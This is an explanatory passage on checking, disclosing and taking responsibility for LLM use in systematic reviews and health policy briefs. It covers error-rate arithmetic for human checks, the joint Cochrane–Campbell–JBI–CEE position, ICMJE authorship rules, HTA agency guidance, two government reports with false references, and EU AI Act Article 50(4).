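Checking everything has limits too. Say the ministry uses a short extraction form with 50 fields for each of its 40 trials, which makes 2,000 items, and the LLM gets 3% of them wrong. A person checks every item and catches 70% of the errors:

errors left = 2,000 × 3% × (1 − 70%) = 60 × 30% = 18

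The check is probably worth doing. At a minute per item, it takes 33 hours, or about 48 minutes for each of the 42 errors it removes.

Now suppose a better LLM gets only 0.5% wrong, which is 10 errors. The checker sees a mistake once every 200 items, gets bored, and catches only 30%. The final data contain 7 errors instead of 18, but the checker has spent the same 33 hours removing just 3 errors, or 11 hours per error.

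Checkers also sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. If this happens to 1% of correct items, it adds about 20 errors whichever LLM the team uses. Checking still reduces the total from 60 to about 37 with the first LLM, but raises it from 10 to about 27 with the second. If a tool is accurate enough, then, an ordinary check of every item could add more errors than it removes. A team can guard against this by asking a second person to approve every change, which takes little time when there are few changes.

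Which errors a review contains matters more than how many. As the section on data extraction showed, one standard error entered in the wrong column can reverse the pooled result, and Tu and colleagues warn that extraction errors may pass into that result undetected. It is reasonable to spend eleven hours to catch such a mistake, but hard to justify spending that long to correct the year a trial began.

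### Better ways to check

People check more effectively if they give their own answer before they see the AI's. Islam and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", which means designing software so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. This design reduced overreliance on AI. The independent extraction suggested earlier for the 240 numbers behind the main blood pressure result works the same way.

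Independent extraction takes as long as working without AI, so the table compares extracting only those numbers independently with extracting everything independently. The table is based on the assumptions that the LLM gets 3% of items wrong, that a person working independently gets 10% wrong, that their errors are unrelated, and that the team settles every disagreement correctly. A quick check catches half the errors, and a full check catches 70%.

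| Arrangement | Errors left in all 2,000 items | Errors left in the 240 numbers behind the main result |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60 | 7.2 |
| Full check of every item | 18 | 2.2 |
| Independent extraction of the 240 numbers, quick check of the rest | 27 | 0.7 |
| Independent extraction of everything | 6 | 0.7 |

The third arrangement leaves more errors than a full check, but only a third as many that could change the blood pressure result. It also produces about 30 disagreements to settle among the 240 numbers, compared with about 250 if everything were extracted independently. In practice, the person and the LLM will sometimes misread a confusing table in the same way, so somewhat more errors would remain than estimated here.

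Links to source passages make checking faster. Elicit, for example, gives a supporting quote from the paper for each screening decision. But a well-chosen passage can also persuade a reviewer that a wrong answer is right. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) describes a tool that highlights relevant text, and its developers warn that explanations may anchor reviewers to the tool's output. They ask for studies that measure the effect on accuracy. Links also work less well for exclusions. If an LLM rejects a trial for not measuring blood pressure, there is no passage to link to, and the reviewer has to search the whole report.

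A team can estimate how many errors its checker misses by planting some. Suppose someone changes 20 of the 2,000 values and keeps a list. The checker catches 14 of the 20, or 70%, along with 42 real errors. If the checker is equally good at spotting both kinds, those 42 are 70% of the real errors, so there were about 60 and about 18 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough, and the number remaining could be anywhere from 6 to 49. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, such as a 6-month result swapped for a 12-month one. A blood pressure changed from 140 to 1,400 is too obvious to be a useful test. Afterwards, someone has to restore all 20 values, including the 6 the checker missed.

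The team can concentrate on the studies that most affect the result. Software can remove each trial in turn, recalculate the pooled effect, and rank the trials by how much it changes, so that people can check those at the top of the list. A trial whose standard error was entered as a standard deviation would appear there. Entering a standard deviation as a standard error is harder to catch, because it can make a trial of 4,000 people look as imprecise as a tiny one, so the trial drops to the bottom of the list and nobody checks it. The team should also look for trials whose weight seems too small for the number of people in them.

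## Who answers for the review and the recommendation

Some errors will get through however carefully a team checks its work. Suppose the ministry hires its health workers, and a year later an outside statistician finds that someone entered a trial's standard error as its standard deviation. Several people may have to answer for different parts of what happened.

| Who | What they answer for | A question they should be able to answer |
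|---|---|---|
| Review authors | Methods and findings | Why did you trust the LLM to extract this number? |
| The organisation that ran the review | Its procedures | Why do your rules let one person check the data instead of two? |
| The panel | The recommendation | Why did you recommend a national programme and not a pilot? |
| The official | The decision | Why did you buy this instead of maternity clinics? |

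A panel can draw an unreasonable recommendation from a flawless review, and the quality of the review doesn't excuse the recommendation. If a panel relied on a competently checked result that turns out to be wrong, it isn't to blame for the error, but it still has to reconsider its recommendation.

### What answering involves

When a number in a review is wrong, the review authors first have to know how it was entered and checked. A log might show that an LLM entered it on a certain date and that a named reviewer approved it. Without a log, the authors can't easily tell which other entries to suspect.

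They also have to give reasons, for example that they tested the LLM on a sample and found few major errors. Asking the LLM why it chose the number is a poor substitute, because its explanation is new text and may not describe how it produced the original answer.

Then they have to correct the error. Say the pooled effect falls from 5 mmHg to 2.5 mmHg, below the ministry's 3 mmHg threshold. The authors publish a correction and tell the ministry, the panel meets again, and the official decides what to do about the health workers already on the payroll.

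Finally, someone bears the consequences of a mistake. The authors might have to retract the review, the organisation might redo it at its own expense, and the official might have to explain the wasted money to parliament. An LLM faces no such consequences. The company that sells it has something to lose, and a contract could make it pay for some errors, but the ministry would still have to explain to the public why it relied on the tool.

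Better tools could keep the log, rerun the analysis and make corrections less frequent, but the people the ministry trusted with the review would still owe it an explanation.

### The joint position statement

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint position on AI. Flemyng and colleagues wrote it for people who publish reviews with any of the four. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They are accountable for the review's content, methods and findings, including how they used AI and how it affected the result.

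Review authors also have to justify using AI. Flemyng and colleagues suggest treating AI as one more trade-off in planning a review, like the choice between a broad question and a quick answer. The team should consider who will use the review, how much error those users could tolerate, and how to reduce the risks. A ministry planning a small pilot could tolerate more error than one about to hire thousands of people.

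The team then needs evidence that the tool suits this review. It can cite published evaluations, and Flemyng and colleagues advise considering independent ones where they exist. It can also cite a well-justified use of the tool in another review of similar scope, but this is weaker evidence, because a good justification doesn't show that the tool worked, and results vary between reviews. If the team is still unsure, it may need to pilot the tool, and it has to judge whether the likely benefit is worth the effort.

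The statement is vaguest about human oversight. It requires oversight and describes weighing trade-offs as the foundation for it, but doesn't specify whether a person must see every output or only a sample. RAISE's task-by-task recommendations, which the statement supports, fill some of this gap. That support isn't independent, because nine of the statement's 13 authors also wrote RAISE, as they disclose, and leaders of the four organisations did the peer review.

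### What authors have to disclose

Under the joint statement, authors should declare their use of AI whenever the AI makes or suggests a judgement. Examples include deciding whether a study is eligible, judging its risk of bias, extracting its data, combining results, rating certainty, drafting text about the strength of the evidence or its implications, and writing plain-language summaries. Authors generally don't need to mention AI that only improved spelling, grammar or structure, although a journal may ask them to.

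The examples don't include drafting the question and the search, but the list isn't meant to be complete. The ministry's team should disclose these uses too, because they affect which studies the review includes.

The table shows what the statement asks authors to report, with invented entries for the ministry's review.

| What to report | What the ministry's team might write |
|---|---|
| Tool, version and dates | The LLM's name and version number, used from 3 to 5 March |
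| Purpose, steps affected and any modifications | Second screener for 10,000 titles and abstracts, with a prompt written by the team |
| Justification and validation | Kept all 14 relevant records in a sample of 3,500 that two people had screened |
| Inputs, outputs, data and code, where practical | The prompt and all 10,000 decisions are in a public repository |
| Steps taken to verify outputs | A second person settled every disagreement between the first person and the LLM |
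| Authors' interests in the tool, and who funded it | One author has done paid work for the developer, which sells subscriptions |
| Limitations and their likely effect | True sensitivity could be as low as 81%, but a trial is lost only if the first person rejects it too |

Flemyng and colleagues also want review authors to state in the protocol that they plan to use AI, and they provide a template for doing so. Readers can then compare the plan with the finished review. If the protocol describes the LLM as a second screener but the review describes it as the only one, the authors need to explain the change.

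Few medical authors seem to disclose using AI. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI to prepare submitted manuscripts. The true rate of use is probably higher. At the JAMA Network journals, the most common disclosed use was correcting or refining language (68%), which the joint statement usually exempts. These figures cover research papers in general, so they don't show how often review teams fail to disclose the uses that matter most.

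### Why an LLM can't be an author

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft it or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of it.

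An LLM that screened 10,000 records and drafted the results section might meet the first two of ICMJE's authorship criteria. But ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* rules out listing chatbots as authors because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work, so even a perfectly accurate LLM would be ineligible.

Under the accountability criterion, authors agree to ensure that questions about any part of the work are properly investigated and resolved, but they don't have to check every part themselves. If a reader questions the Spanish trial reports, for example, the ministry's statistician must make sure that someone rereads them, but doesn't have to do it personally.

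ICMJE tells journals to require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI to produce the work. Authors who did should describe how they used it in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the paper. They should review and edit what the AI produced and make sure quotations have full citations. Failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct.

In January 2026, ICMJE added a section called *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which says that authors, peer reviewers and editors should all disclose which AI tool they used and for what purpose. That month, ICMJE (2026) also added a recommendation that all authors be able to review the data behind a study's results, and editors may ask which authors had access to the data and took part in the analysis. This recommendation isn't specific to AI, but it would help an author whose colleagues send only a finished table from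 an LLM.

### What health technology assessment bodies accept

Bodies that assess whether health systems should pay for treatments often receive systematic reviews from the companies that make those treatments. The company is responsible for the review it submits, and the assessment body for the conclusions it draws from that review.

For *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* (2026), Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini searched the websites of the 53 members of an international network of health technology assessment agencies. By October 2025, only three had published official guidance on AI in evidence generation: the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) in the United Kingdom, Canada's Drug Agency, and IQWiG in Germany.

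NICE's 2024 position is cautious and emphasises transparency, rigour and human supervision. Canada's Drug Agency built on it in 2025, encouraging people to use AI only where it is appropriate and adds value. Abogunrin and colleagues report that NICE accepts that AI can help to write searches, classify study designs and decide which records people should read first. IQWiG supports machine learning for developing searches and allows validated classifiers to assist with screening. Neither had made formal recommendations on using AI to extract data or assess risk of bias. A company that uses an LLM to extract cost data for NICE therefore can't cite a rule permitting this.

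Abogunrin and colleagues also examined 111 published health reviews that reported using AI, and concluded that none used it fully autonomously. Some individual steps were fully automated, however. Custom software screened citations in one review, and a program identified themes in the data in another. It was often unclear how much people had done at each stage, so a reader who questioned an exclusion might not know whether a person had ever considered the study.

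The findings on guidance may already be out of date, and only one reviewer did the screening. At least one of the researchers works for the drug company Roche, which has an interest in faster reviews that assessment bodies will accept.

### Two government reports with false references

In February 2025, President Trump created the Make America Healthy Again Commission and gave it 100 days to assess the causes of chronic disease in American children. The commission published its report on 22 May. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies it cited didn't appear to exist. The report named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of one of them, a paper on teenagers' mental health, but she said she hadn't written it. NOTUS also found that the report had misrepresented some real studies.

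The Washington Post then found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's tools attach to sources. The marker is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT or a similar tool to find or format references, but it doesn't show who wrote the text. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and referred questions about AI to the health department.

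The report came out under the name of the commission, chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and didn't name the people who drafted it. The government replaced it with a corrected version, and the health department said the substance hadn't changed. In September, the commission published a strategy that built on the report.

The second case is from the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to deal with its shortage of health workers. The government released the plan in May 2025. In November, The Independent, a news outlet in the province, reported that the plan had at least four citations to papers that the outlet couldn't find or that didn't exist. Some supported claims about cost-effectiveness, and some named real researchers who had never worked on such a paper.

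Deloitte disclosed more about its use of AI than the American government had, but only after the report. It said AI had not written the plan but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". The firm stood by its recommendations and said it would correct the citations without changing the findings. The provincial government had published the plan, so it also had to answer for accepting a document whose references nobody had checked well enough.

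In both cases, the organisation responsible for the mistake also announced that the mistake made no difference. This could be true, since a claim can be correct even if its reference is false, but correcting the reference list doesn't prove it. To prove it, the organisation would have to list every claim that relied on a false reference, find real evidence for each claim or remove it, and then check whether the recommendations still follow.

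Looking up references is tedious but cheap. The American report had 522 footnotes. At two minutes each, checking that every source exists would take about 17 hours, or an afternoon for five people. Checking a few would not have been enough. With seven false references among 522, the chance of finding at least one in a random 20 is

1 − (1 − 20/522)⁷ ≈ 24%

Software could do most of this by searching for each title in a database, and people could look up the titles it couldn't match. Checking that each source supports the claim beside it takes much longer.

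These cases are probably weak evidence of how often AI errors get into government health documents. Neither document was a systematic review, and journalists can expose a non-existent paper with an ordinary search. If an LLM had left the missing nurses out of the ministry's brief, every reference would still be real, and outsiders would be much less likely to notice the omission.

### Europe's labelling rule

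European Union law now gives organisations a reason to review AI-written text before they publish it. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires them to disclose when they have used AI to generate or manipulate text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

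The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. It covers public authorities, and the Commission lists public health among matters of public interest. Organisations don't have to label text they generated before that date. Makers of AI systems have a grace period until December for a different duty, which is to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

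A brief that stays inside a ministry isn't published, so the rule doesn't apply until the ministry releases it. The guidelines by the European Commission (2026) explain what a ministry would then need for the exemption:

| Requirement | What the Commission says |
|---|---|
| Human review | Someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance, and at least checks the facts |
| Editorial control, the alternative to human review | A responsible editor or body can approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds |
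| Editorial responsibility | A person or organisation holds ultimate legal responsibility, with its name or function and contact details easy to find |

To qualify for the exemption, a person must review the substance of the text, not just correct its grammar or approve it. A second AI system can't do the review. The exemption no longer applies if someone uses AI to make substantive changes afterward, so a press officer who has a chatbot shorten an approved brief would need to send the new version back for review or label it.

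If these rules had covered the two reports above, officials would have struggled to claim the exemption unless someone had checked the references. But they could have published the same text with a label, because Article 50(4) doesn't prohibit unreviewed AI-written health advice. Readers can't tell from a label which parts of the text are wrong.

The exemption also means that readers of a reviewed brief may never learn that AI helped to write it. The joint position statement requires review authors to disclose AI's part in any judgement, even if people checked all of it. The European rule is more useful for setting a minimum for who must read a document than for deciding what to tell readers. A ministry that wants outsiders to be able to question its methods should disclose both the AI use and the review.

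### Does a signature only assign blame?

Suppose the ministry's deputy director receives a 60-page brief at five in the afternoon, and the minister will announce the programme at nine the next morning. She signs it without being able to see the trial reports or the prompts. If a number turns out to be wrong, she will be formally responsible, while the people who chose the tool and set the deadline may escape notice. Her signature doesn't make the brief more accurate, and it may do harm because readers will assume that she checked it.

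This is a good objection to asking for her signature under these conditions, but people can reasonably sign for work they couldn't check themselves. Ministers couldn't reread 40 trials before LLMs existed either. They relied on other people, and it is fair to ask whether they did so sensibly. We can't expect the deputy director to spot a standard error in the wrong column, but we could expect her to ask whether a statistician had looked at the main result, and to refuse to sign if nobody could tell her.

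An organisation can have a duty to correct an error even when nobody is to blame. Two competent people might independently extract the same wrong number because they both misread a confusing table. Neither was careless, but the organisation still owes the ministry a correction and should probably pay for it. The organisation usually buys the tools and sets the deadlines, so bearing the cost gives it a reason to change them. Blaming the deputy director would mostly teach other officials to avoid signing things.

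Signatures could be more specific. A librarian could sign for the references, a statistician for the main result and the deputy director for the wording of the recommendation, with each stating what they checked. The final signer would answer for whether those checks were adequate and whether anything was left out. This takes more effort than putting one name on the cover, but after an error it would be much easier to work out what went wrong.

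### What the signer needs

The deputy director needs enough time to check what she signs for, or to make sure others have checked it. Suppose the brief has 60 references and its recommendation depends on ten main claims.

| Check | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Look up all 60 references, at 2 minutes each | 2 hours |
| Trace the ten main claims to the review, at 20 minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes |
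| Compare the wording with the certainty ratings and the reasons for them | 1 hour |
| Read the record of AI use and question the review team | 2 hours |
| Total | 8 hours 20 minutes |

That is about a working day. The signer could delegate the references and some of the tracing, but an hour at the end of the afternoon isn't enough for the rest. If an LLM saves the review team several weeks, the ministry can give her one day of that time.

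She also needs the full review, the extracted data, the trial reports and the record of what AI did, and someone who can answer questions about them. This is hardest to arrange when a consulting firm does the work, because the firm may keep its prompts and working files. ICMJE recommends that agreements for sponsored research expressly give authors access to the data. A government could put a similar clause in its consulting contracts, requiring the firm to disclose its use of AI and hand over the records before the final payment.

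Finally, she has to be able to refuse to sign the brief. The Commission's definition of editorial control includes the authority to alter or reject a text, but formal authority is of little use if the minister has already promised an announcement. The ministry could schedule the announcement for after the review and prepare a shorter statement in case the brief isn't ready. If a superior overrules her, the superior should sign instead, and the ministry should keep her objections on file.

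The ministry could check whether this power is real by looking at how often signers use it. If the deputy director has approved the last 50 briefs without changing a word, the drafts may all have been excellent, or she may not have been reading them closely. The ministry could also plant an error in a draft, as in the extraction check described earlier, and see whether she sends it back.
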